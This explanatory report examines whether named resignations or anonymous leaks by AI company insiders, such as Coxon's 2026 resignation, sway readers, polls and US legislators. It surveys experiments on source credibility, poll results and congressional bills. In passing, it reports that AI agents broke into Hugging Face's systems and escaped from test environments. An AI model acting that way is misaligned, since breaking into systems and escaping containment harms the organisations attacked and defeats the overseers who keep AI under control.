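Finally, researchers have measured different things. A reader can believe a story because it appeared in a trusted newspaper without having any opinion about the unnamed person in it, or find the source convincing and still think the newspaper is biased. Among Matthews' students, ratings of a story's believability and accuracy were only moderately correlated (0.5, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). *Effect of source attribution on perception of online news stories* (Sundar, 1998) found that adding quotes from sources raised readers' ratings of a story's credibility and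 quality, but not of its newsworthiness or how much they liked it.

For an employee who wants to warn the public about a skipped test, message credibility matters most, meaning how far readers believe the story.

### Why people object more than they react

Unnamed sources look like a serious problem in surveys but a fairly minor one in the experiments. Both findings can be right, because a survey question draws attention to something that people may barely notice when they read the news.

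In the American Press Institute's account of the 2018 survey, 43% of adults said they knew little or nothing about what "attribution" means in journalism. They could still notice when a story doesn't name its source, but they have probably not thought much about it. Readers have also had decades to get used to unnamed sources, which appeared in almost half of the front-page stories in The New York Times and The Washington Post in 1978 and in about a quarter in 2008, according to Poynter (2011).

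People answering a survey may also be thinking of different stories from the ones in the experiments. When Pew ran its survey in early 2020, Americans were arguing about an unnamed official who had attacked President Trump in a newspaper essay and then a book. A Republican who told Pew that journalists should never use unnamed sources may have had that official in mind, and might not object to an unnamed engineer describing a safety test.

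People do react to small differences in wording when they can compare two versions. Reynolds Journalism Institute's *No Comment* (2026) describes a survey of 1,021 American news consumers aged 18 to 64, in which 20% said they trust a story less when it reports that somebody had "no comment". The researchers also showed all the respondents two short clips from local television news. One included a version of "no comment", and the other included a promise to update the story when the reporter heard back. Respondents rated the second clip higher on every measure of credibility. The clips may have differed in other ways, so the wording may not explain all of the difference in ratings.

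Similarly, each of the 48 participants in Sundar's study read three stories with quotes and three without. Comparing each person's ratings of the two kinds removes much of the variation between people, so researchers can detect smaller effects. Reading both kinds may also make people more aware of what is missing.

Newspaper readers usually see one version of a story and have nothing to compare it with. But in the autumn of 2026, Coxon's resignation and the OpenAI security story came only three weeks apart. Readers may have noticed the missing names in the second story more than usual, as they would in an experiment that shows everyone both versions.

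### Documents as a substitute for names

When an employee gives a reporter a document, readers don't have to rely only on the employee's word. Sparks and Wagner (2025), in *Audience perceptions of government documents as news sources*, tested the value of documents in general. In two experiments, readers rated information from government and elite sources as more credible than information from the other sources tested, and information from social media as less credible.

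The Brechner Center's *Study: Citing records in news stories increases credibility* (2025) describes an online experiment with 1,210 American residents. Participants read routine news stories about bridge safety, food recalls or water quality. Some versions attributed the information to public records that journalists had obtained through freedom of information requests. Others attributed it to academic experts or social media, or gave no source. Readers found the versions with public records the most credible and informative. Versions that cited social media did no better than those with no source.

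This suggests that leaked documents, such as OpenAI's exit agreements, might also make a story more credible.

But the experiment did not test leaks, which lack some advantages of public records. An agency releases a public record officially, and other people can usually request the same one. Readers have to trust the newspaper that a leaked memo is genuine, unless the company confirms it. The leaker may also have picked the most damaging pages. Freedom of information laws generally cover government bodies, not private companies, so a reporter can seldom use them to get OpenAI's test schedule. Sparks and Wagner also did not compare a document with an unnamed employee describing it, so their results don't show how much a source would gain by handing over the document.

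Leaks may also provoke reactions that a report on bridge safety does not. Sparks and Hutchens, in *Leaking Trust*, studied coverage of a rare leak from the US Supreme Court. Some participants saw a liberal argument and others a conservative one. Reading about the leak did not by itself change their trust in the court or in the coverage. Its effect depended on their political ideology and on how fair they thought the judicial process was. Participants rated their trust in institutions, not whether they thought the leak was genuine, so they may well have believed it without changing their opinion of the court. Readers who already distrust OpenAI could likewise react to a leaked memo differently from those who admire the company.

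Social media's poor result is also relevant to resignations, because Coxon announced his on X. Readers might put little trust in a news story that reports "posts on social media". But most stories about Coxon also said that he had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, which probably mattered more to readers than where he had posted.

### How far the results apply to AI companies

None of these experiments appears to have used a story about an AI company or compared an unnamed employee with a colleague who had resigned under their own name. The closest is Smith's whistle-blowing story, in which readers hardly cared whether the source was named. That result is mildly encouraging for the two OpenAI employees who described their warnings to executives, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would have been more convincing if they had resigned.

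Readers may take a resignation as evidence of sincerity, and experiments that only add a name to a story can't measure that effect. Coxon's advantage over an unnamed source might therefore be larger than the experiments suggest. It might also be smaller, because participants normally don't read what hostile journalists have discovered about a source.

The warnings themselves are also unusual. *Source v. Content Effects on Judgments of News Believability* (1994) reports an experiment in which 516 people read different kinds of messages from sources with different reputations, and responded more favourably to a more innocuous message. "AI could kill us all" is far from innocuous. Readers may find such a warning hard to believe whoever gives it, which could make a credible name either more valuable or nearly useless. They would not have the same difficulty with an unnamed employee's report that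 a test took one week instead of four.

Readers may also react differently to political stories than to AI stories. *Same Scandal, Different Standards* (2021) tested how 591 people reacted to a whistle-blower scandal. How much detail they thought journalists should reveal depended on how their ideology related to the publisher and to the target of the accusation, although openness from the editors could change their views. People may therefore demand a name more firmly when they dislike the accusation. Americans' opinions about AI divide less neatly by party than their opinions about politicians, so the demand for names in AI stories might depend more on whether readers like the company or already fear the technology.

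Researchers usually collect ratings soon after people finish reading, but a source's effect can fade with time. A reader who distrusts an unnamed engineer today may later remember the claim and forget who made it.

A better experiment would use one claim about an AI company and vary only its source: a named employee, an unnamed employee, a named former employee who had resigned over the issue, or an unnamed former employee who had done so. Each reader would see one version, so the researchers could separate the effect of naming the source from the effect of the resignation. With 400 readers per version, or 1,600 in total, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two versions. That is about 400 more people than took part in the experiment about bridges, food recalls and water.

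## Does either form change public opinion about AI?

Nobody has shown that Coxon's resignation, or any story from unnamed employees, changed what the public thinks about AI. In September 2026 large majorities of Americans told pollsters that AI worried them, but majorities had said much the same before Coxon resigned. The pollsters do not appear to have asked about him. Experiments on other topics suggest that a credible source can be more persuasive than a less credible one at first, and that this advantage can disappear within a month.

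### Seeing a warning and changing one's mind

The number of views, which passed 150 million within two days, doesn't show that Coxon changed public opinion, though people who think so usually cite it. A view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, somewhere in the world. That person may have soon forgotten it, dismissed it as nonsense, or believed it without changing their mind about what governments should do.

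A warning can reach many people and persuade few of them. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 40 of every 100 American adults see a warning that AI companies should slow down. A month later 30 of them remember it, and 20 of those believe it. Twelve of the 20 already wanted a slowdown. The warning persuades two of the other eight, so support for a slowdown rises by two percentage points.

A 2-point rise would be an impressive result for one person's warning, but an ordinary poll would probably miss it. If two polls each have a margin of error of 3 points, the margin for the difference between them is about 4 points. Pollsters would need nearly 10,000 people in each poll to have a good chance of detecting a 2-point rise.

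These stages don't always come in order. Someone can become more worried about AI because of a post and later forget having read it, so asking people what they remember would miss part of the effect.

### The polls of September 2026

Pollsters ran at least four national surveys in the three weeks after the resignation. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the first, which the firm Public First ran for Politico. Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026) reports the second, by Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos. The third is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarizes the fourth, from the AP-NORC Center at the University of Chicago.

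| Poll | Dates | Adults | Margin of error | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 | 2.2 points | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | 3 points | 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 | 3.5 points | 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival |
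| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | 2.9 points | 64% thought AI was developing too fast |

The headline figures combine people with very different levels of worry. Quinnipiac's 73% consists of 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. In the Politico poll, 17% thought it "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate.

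Many Americans were also more worried about a danger other than the one Coxon had warned of. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Both groups might support regulation, and 86% of all respondents wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

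Support for slowing AI down depended heavily on the choices that pollsters offered.

| Poll | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Pause development because AI is "good enough", or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing development would be a good thing, or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | Four options, including stopping until it is possible to evaluate the systems' safety, and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

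Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) added the last two Quinnipiac figures together and reported that nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping. Someone could therefore quote 48%, 55% or 77% from polls taken within two weeks of each other. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A pollster who asked about a slowdown before Coxon resigned and a pause afterwards could easily have mistaken the change in wording for a change in opinion.

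### What pollsters asked about insiders

The four polls included questions about the people who run AI companies, but none appears to have included a question about Coxon, his resignation or trust in AI company employees.

About half of the respondents to the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, discussed these results alongside Coxon's resignation and concluded that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". But Coxon was not an AI leader, and he had accused the leaders of being less frank in public than in private.

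Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This is compatible with the Politico result, since people can think an executive is sincerely afraid of a technology and still not trust them to control it. Distrust of executives might make the public more willing to believe an employee who criticises them, or it might extend to everybody who has worked for them, but the poll did not ask about employees.

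In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which has the only figure on how many people had noticed the news, 69% said they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Some of them probably learned about Coxon at the same time, but the question was about the companies. People also tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news.

### Comparisons with earlier polls

Comparing answers to the same question before and after the resignation avoids the problem of wording. The Quinnipiac University Poll had asked some of its questions in March, in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and one of those in April 2025 too. Reuters/Ipsos had asked about AI's effect on society as recently as August.

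| Question | Earlier results | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% |
| I would oppose an AI data centre in my community (Quinnipiac) | 65% in March 2026 | 72% |

The first row shows no sign that Coxon made people more negative about AI. The increase came between April 2025 and March 2026, well before he resigned. The 2-point fall since then is within the margin of error for the difference, which is nearly 5 points. The 3-point rise in the second row could also be due to chance, although the September figure was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March.

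The rise in the third row is harder to attribute to chance. Claims Journal connects opposition to data centres with higher electricity prices, whereas Coxon's warning was about superintelligence. Over the same six months, Quinnipiac measured a clear change in opinion on a local issue that had little to do with his warning, but no clear change on whether AI would do more harm than good.

This is only weak evidence against an effect. Someone who read Coxon's posts and became afraid of extinction might still expect AI to be useful in daily life, and so give Quinnipiac the same answer as before. Asking people the same question about extinction repeatedly would be a much better test.

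Older polls show that the fear was not new. In May 2023, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). In August 2025, 67% expected AI to have consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). The wording of these polls differs too much from that of the 2026 ones to calculate a trend, but Coxon clearly did not create the 63% majority in the Politico poll.

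Attitudes toward AI were also getting worse on other measures before he resigned. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, online by the day before his announcement, found that more Americans than in past years thought AI did more harm than good, and fewer trusted businesses to use it responsibly.

### Why the polls cannot isolate Coxon's effect

Even a sharp rise in worry in September would have had several possible causes. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and more than 1,100 AI company employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI announced a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models on the day Coxon resigned. Four days later, Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea. All four polls began after that, during an election campaign in which data centres were already an issue.

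The effect of Amodei's essay is especially difficult to separate from that of the resignation because Coxon may have helped prompt the essay, which opened with two of his concerns. If the essay made people more worried, Coxon would be partly responsible, but a poll could not measure how much he contributed.

A pollster who had interviewed 1,000 people a day from 5 to 11 September could have compared answers from before and after Coxon's posts without including the essay, although the mathematical result would still have complicated the comparison. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that put the same questions to about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July. A third round in the autumn would have measured change more reliably than polls with different wording. But the second round ended on 19 July, before the public knew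 about the attack on Hugging Face, so any change would reflect the attack as well as the resignation.

The polls provide even less evidence about the effect of unnamed sources. The New York Times published its story on OpenAI's security about three weeks after the resignation, when the last of the four polls was ending or had already ended, so the polls could hardly have measured its effect.

### Whether a credible source changes minds

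Researchers can avoid these problems by giving people the same message but attributing it to different sources. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss had students read articles on four subjects, including whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. They told some students that the submarine article came from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda.

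Hovland and Weiss counted the students who moved towards an article's position and subtracted those who moved away. Across the four subjects, the net shift was about 23% with a credible source and 7% with a less credible one. Four weeks later, credible sources no longer had an advantage, as their net shift had fallen to about 12% and the shift for less credible ones had risen to about 14%.

Oppenheimer and Pravda differed far more than a named engineer and an unnamed one do. Also, an experiment with real sources cannot easily separate credibility from familiarity or political sympathy. In *When Do Sources Persuade?*, Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022) dealt with the second problem by inventing a news outlet called 24hr Nation.

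The participants were 2,497 Americans recruited in the autumn of 2020. Some were told that the outlet had won an award for independence and later that it met all the standards of a media watchdog, which was also fictional. Others were told that it had won a mock award for bad journalism and severely violated the watchdog's standards. A third group saw only the outlet's name and logo. All participants then read opinion articles supposedly by the outlet's editors.

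The descriptions changed what people thought of the outlet. The negative description lowered trust by about half a point on a five-point scale, and about half of the effects on perceived credibility remained roughly six days later. People's opinions on policy were harder to change.

- **Subsidised short-time work.** This was a policy that few Americans had strong feelings about. The article had no measurable effect at first, but when the researchers asked again several days later, its readers were 0.19 points more favourable on a five-point scale. The outlet's credibility made no statistically significant difference either time.
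- **Gun rights.** An article in favour of gun rights moved readers 0.22 points in the opposite direction when they knew nothing about the outlet, but 0.34 points in the intended direction when they had read praise of it. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for readers' other characteristics.
- **Tariffs.** Praise for the outlet changed the effect of an article supporting tariffs from −0.18 to +0.38 points, and this result survived the adjustment. But criticism of the outlet also seemed to make the article more persuasive.

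The last finding suggests that readers may have responded partly to knowing something about the outlet, good or bad. If so, a named source like Coxon might benefit from familiarity even while critics are attacking him, though this is a guess based on one unexpected result.

The experiment shows that people can trust a source more without being more persuaded by it. The researchers had expected credibility to matter on the less partisan subject, but found evidence of an effect only on guns and tariffs. AI falls somewhere between the more and less partisan subjects. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise human control.

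No published experiment seems to have varied who delivers a warning about AI. The closest work is a 2025 study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, which varied the message in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Headlines about catastrophic risks from AI made readers more concerned about those risks. A warning can therefore raise concern, at least for a short time, even when no prominent person delivers it.

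### What readers believe a month later

Psychologists use the term "sleeper effect" for the delayed gain that Hovland and Weiss found with less credible sources. The usual explanation is that people remember a claim for longer than they remember their reason to doubt it.

Suppose a claim from a named source shifts readers' opinions by 10 points on some scale, and half of that shift remains after a month. An unnamed source shifts opinions less, but only a quarter of the difference between the two sources' effects remains after a month.

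| Source | Shift immediately | Shift after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Named | 10 | 5 |
| Unnamed, with a small discount | 10 − 2 = 8 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Unnamed, with a large discount | 10 − 8 = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

With the small discount, both kinds of source lose influence, but the gap between them shrinks from 2 points to half a point. The unnamed source becomes more persuasive over time only if readers discounted it heavily at first. This matches a 2004 meta-analysis combining the results of many experiments, in which Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that persuasion grew over time when both the arguments and the reason for doubt had made a strong first impression.

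The experiments on unnamed sources mostly found small discounts, so the small-discount row is the better guide to a typical news story. Readers of the OpenAI security story probably did not become more convinced by October, but the missing names may have mattered less by then.

Kumkale and Albarracín also found that persuasion grew more when people learned the reason for doubt after reading the message. In most news stories, readers learn that a source is unnamed as they read the claim, so they may build their doubts into their first judgment and keep them. But many people had read Coxon's warning weeks before Pirate Wires reported that a public relations firm had been booking his interviews. If that report made them doubt him, the doubt may have faded sooner than their memory of the warning.

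Reminding people of the source can restore the original difference. In 1953 Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some people who the source was before measuring their opinions a second time, and the credible source regained its advantage. News coverage regularly gives such reminders. Journalists who return to Coxon's warning usually name him, and those who return to the security story usually mention that its sources were unnamed.

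Claims that deserved doubt also become more believable as that doubt fades. A reader who was rightly sceptical of the Q* story in 2023 could years later remember only the claim that OpenAI researchers had discovered something dangerous.

### An experiment that could answer the question

Researchers could test all this by adding a policy question and a delayed follow-up to the experiment proposed earlier, which varies only the source of a claim. The claim could be that managers at a fictional AI company cut a safety test from four weeks to one.

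1. They ask participants whether the government should make AI companies delay new models until outsiders have tested them.
2. They randomly divide participants into four groups. Three read a news story containing the claim, from an unnamed employee, a named employee or a named employee who has resigned over it. The fourth reads about something unrelated.
3. They ask how far participants believe the story they read, and repeat the policy question.
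4. Four weeks later they repeat the policy question, and only then ask what participants remember of the story and its source. Asking about the source first could bring back a discount that had faded.

The fourth group would show whether the story changed anyone's views. The study would have to be large because effects on policy opinions are usually small. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups would take nearly 1,600 people in each at the follow-up. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess kept about 65% of their participants to the end, and at that rate the researchers would have to start with about 9,600 people. Using each person's answer from the first step could cut that number by about half. The researchers could then repeat the study with Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone, since a name may matter more for a forecast than for a claim about the length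 of a test.

Such an experiment could not measure how many people a warning reaches, because the researchers decide who reads it. Suppose a named resignation changes the minds of 2% of the people who see it and an unnamed story changes the minds of 1.5%. If the resignation reaches 40% of adults and the story reaches 10%, the resignation changes the minds of 0.8% of adults and the story 0.15%. Most of that difference would come from audience size. Leike and Sharma also gave their names, but they reached far fewer people than Coxon.

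## What has moved legislators and regulators

By early December 2026, no warning from inside an AI company, named or unnamed, had led Congress to pass a law on AI safety. Both kinds had repeatedly drawn legislators' attention, often within days. But most of the 2026 inquiries followed incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and legislators had started work on the main federal bills before Coxon resigned.

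### Attention, inquiries and laws

People who say that a whistleblower "moved Congress" may only mean that some members paid attention. A member can post on X, give a speech or write to a company with questions, but a member acting alone cannot compel the company to answer.

An inquiry takes more commitment. A committee or agency assigns staff to it and can often issue subpoenas, which are enforceable orders to hand over documents or testify.

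A law is much harder to get. Both chambers of Congress must pass the bill, which normally takes 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto it. A warning could alarm hundreds of members without any bill becoming law.

### Letters and a hearing in 2024

On 12 July 2024 the Washington Post, relying on unnamed insiders, reported that OpenAI had hurried its tests of GPT-4o. Ten days later five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research, and whether it would stop enforcing its non-disparagement agreements. They also asked it to let government agencies test its next major model before release. OpenAI could answer all of this from its own records, so the senators did not need to know who had talked to the Post.

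Altman responded publicly on 1 August. He repeated the 20% promise and said OpenAI had been working with the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, on early access to its next model. The institute announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of the month. Altman's wording suggests the talks were already under way, so the senators may only have hurried the announcement.

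On 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman, citing the Right to Warn letter. They asked how OpenAI protected whistleblowers and handled conflicts of interest. They also raised an early test of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing, the one specific complaint that Platformer had found in Kokotajlo's interview.

Insiders who spoke under their own names have testified before Congress. On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley heard from Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, and from former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who had signed the Right to Warn letter by name, testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers there could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

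Saunders made this specific claim about security publicly to legislators nearly two years before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. He was describing a different weakness, so nobody can say that acting on his testimony would have prevented the attack. But Congress passed no AI safety law in response to his testimony, which shows that an insider giving their name is not always enough to make Congress act.

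In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which includes protections for AI company employees who report serious risks. It gave insiders part of what the Right to Warn signers had asked for, though legislators also had other reasons to pass it.

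### Bills that were already in progress

In 2026, legislators were working on AI legislation well before Coxon resigned. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists three bills from July alone, the month the public learned that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. On 30 July, Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, said that she and John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*).

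Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest. Euronews' *A gamble with our lives* (2026) reports that on 3 September they unveiled a bill that would permanently ban developing superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years.

| Bill | Main proposal | Public by |
|---|---|---|
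| Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill | A federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | September 2025 |
| Secure AI Development Act | A framework for testing models before deployment, and voluntary incident reports | 21 July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut down their most powerful systems | 23 July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI | July 2026 |
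| Klobuchar and Thune's bill | Safeguards against the risks of advanced AI | 30 July 2026 (announced) |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI | 3 September 2026 |

Every bill in the table was public or promised before 8 September. Sanders and Casar's bill contained the idea closest to Coxon's, a temporary ban on improving models, five days before he posted. Members who had written none of these bills were also asking questions. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that 51 House Democrats signed letters in August asking the two companies to explain how their agents had escaped from test environments, and calling for hearings.

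### Three weeks in September

Coxon posted on Tuesday 8 September. By Friday dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Sanders said he and Casar would soon introduce their ban. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, a temporary panel devoted to one subject. No earlier insider from an AI company had prompted a similar response in Congress.

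The leaders who controlled the legislative timetable were less impressed. The House was due to meet for only four more days before the November election. Its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on data centres but gave no sign of wanting to regulate AI more broadly.

On 10 September, Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Klobuchar and Thune were negotiating it with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. By the next morning, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had raised concerns, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) was predicting a "rocky road ahead".

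Senate negotiators were working on a bill to settle what would happen when a company built something dangerous. Two Senate aides told Reuters that the bill would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give federal courts a role (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. Someone who agreed with everything Coxon wrote could still have opposed overriding state laws, because some states had moved faster than Congress.

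A week after the resignation, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) linked several new bipartisan efforts to the current and former employees who had gone public. One of these, a caucus for small AI businesses, planned to start work on a federal framework. The warnings had also revived interest in older proposals, including the kill switch bill and the FRONTIER Act. Trahan, who had written to Altman in 2024, was one of the FRONTIER Act's two main champions.

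In the same article, Solender reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their evaluation bill. They explained the urgency by pointing to AI agents that had already hacked into public websites and systems. These incidents, they wrote, "have removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do.

By 16 September there was little chance of passing anything before the election. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported that Senator John Kennedy would still seek unanimous consent for a kill switch bill. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill quickly without a recorded vote, but any senator can stop it by objecting. Republican senators, including Cruz, blocked attempts to fast-track AI safety bills this way during September.

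Another proposal, on 24 September, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure requirements on certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Five days later the main talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

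That same day, 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it committed the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax two weeks earlier, so the accord was a change of tone. It gave the government no new power to stop a company that ignored it.

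The New York Times also published its story about the two unnamed OpenAI employees on 29 September. That was too late to influence the negotiations over the accord, and the House had already gone into recess until after the election. Comparing the response to this story with the response to Coxon would therefore be unfair to unnamed sources.

### How much of the Senate bill Coxon can claim

LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, wrote that, according to Semafor's sources, Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) went further, saying that his post had united three senators after years of hearings had failed to do so. It also claimed that Congress had ignored earlier insiders, although a Senate subcommittee had questioned four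 of them in 2024.

The dates do not support the strong version of this claim. Klobuchar announced the bill 40 days before Coxon resigned. She and Thune had introduced an AI bill together as early as November 2023, and Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025) mentioned their past work on one. In July, Klobuchar had also promised the new bill for about the same time as Semafor's later "as early as next week."

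The resignation probably had a smaller effect, making the senators' work more urgent and leading colleagues who had taken little interest in AI to ask about it. It may also have helped bring in Cruz, since Klobuchar had mentioned only Thune in July. But Cruz's committee has the main responsibility for AI in the Senate, so the other two would have needed to talk to him anyway.

OpenAI was lobbying too. LaCasse reports that on 9 September the company emailed congressional offices, urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". A senator who became more interested in the bill that week could have been responding to Coxon, to OpenAI, to constituents who had read Coxon's posts, or to the summer's hacking incidents.

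In California, Newsom signed two AI safety bills on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. SB 813 creates a system for approving independent organisations to assess the risks of new models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Coxon's resignation could at most have affected when Newsom signed them, because the state legislature had already passed both bills before its session ended on 31 August.

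### From the autumn to December

The most forceful official action of the autumn came from the FTC, which in October sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding documents about recent security incidents and the companies' safeguards. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the subpoenas as part of a continuing investigation into whether AI firms had broken consumer protection law. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

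The subpoenas came about two weeks after the Times story on OpenAI's security, but the investigation had begun before the subpoenas were issued and also covered marketing and privacy. Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon, had warned investors that it expected disproportionate scrutiny from the government, so the FTC may have had political reasons for its interest in the company. No public evidence shows that an insider prompted the inquiry.

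Hawley's inquiry has a clearer origin. LaCasse reports that Hawley wrote to Altman about plans for a Senate subcommittee to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. The Senate didn't need a leak or a resignation to learn of the attack, because Hugging Face itself had disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later.

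Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, and its head, Jay Clayton, promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it privately in Congress. Under the draft, registered outside evaluators would test the most advanced models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The government could ask a court to block a model only if the model created a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Safety advocates complained that this was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

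Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays a report that the three had been close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold. Anthropic supported requiring companies to disclose risks publicly, but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. Insiders such as Coxon, who had said he was leaving the industry, can make legislators want a bill, but company lobbyists are still there when legislators settle the details.

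In the election on 3 November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers. On 24 November Axios published its report on unreleased models, citing unnamed sources. Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that by the next day four senators had called for action. Mark Kelly wanted independent examiners inside AI companies, and Sanders wanted an immediate pause. Schatz, who had led the letter about GPT-4o, said it was indefensible to put the matter off until next year. This was his second public response to a story whose sources he may never have been able to identify.

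Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found that many of the committee chairs due to take over when the new Congress met in January were promising to investigate AI companies. These promises matter more than the August letters because the majority party controls the committees and most of their subpoenas. As of 1 December, the Democrats had not decided whether to create a select committee on AI, and some incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' powers. Several AI bills were still waiting for Congress to act, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

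### Outcomes compared

| Case | Mode | What insiders asked for | First official response | Binding result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn letter, June 2024 | Named and anonymous | Freedom to raise concerns about risks | Warren and Trahan's letter to OpenAI | California's SB 53 grants part of it |
| GPT-4o story, July 2024 | Unnamed | No specific request | Letter from five senators | None |
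| Letter on SB 1047, September 2024 | Mostly named | Newsom's signature | Veto | None |
| Senate testimony, September 2024 | Named | Government oversight of AI companies | Questions from senators at the hearing | No federal law |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Named and anonymous | US support for tools to pace AI | Endorsement by Gottheimer | None |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Named | Possibly a temporary ban | Dozens of members call for action | None |
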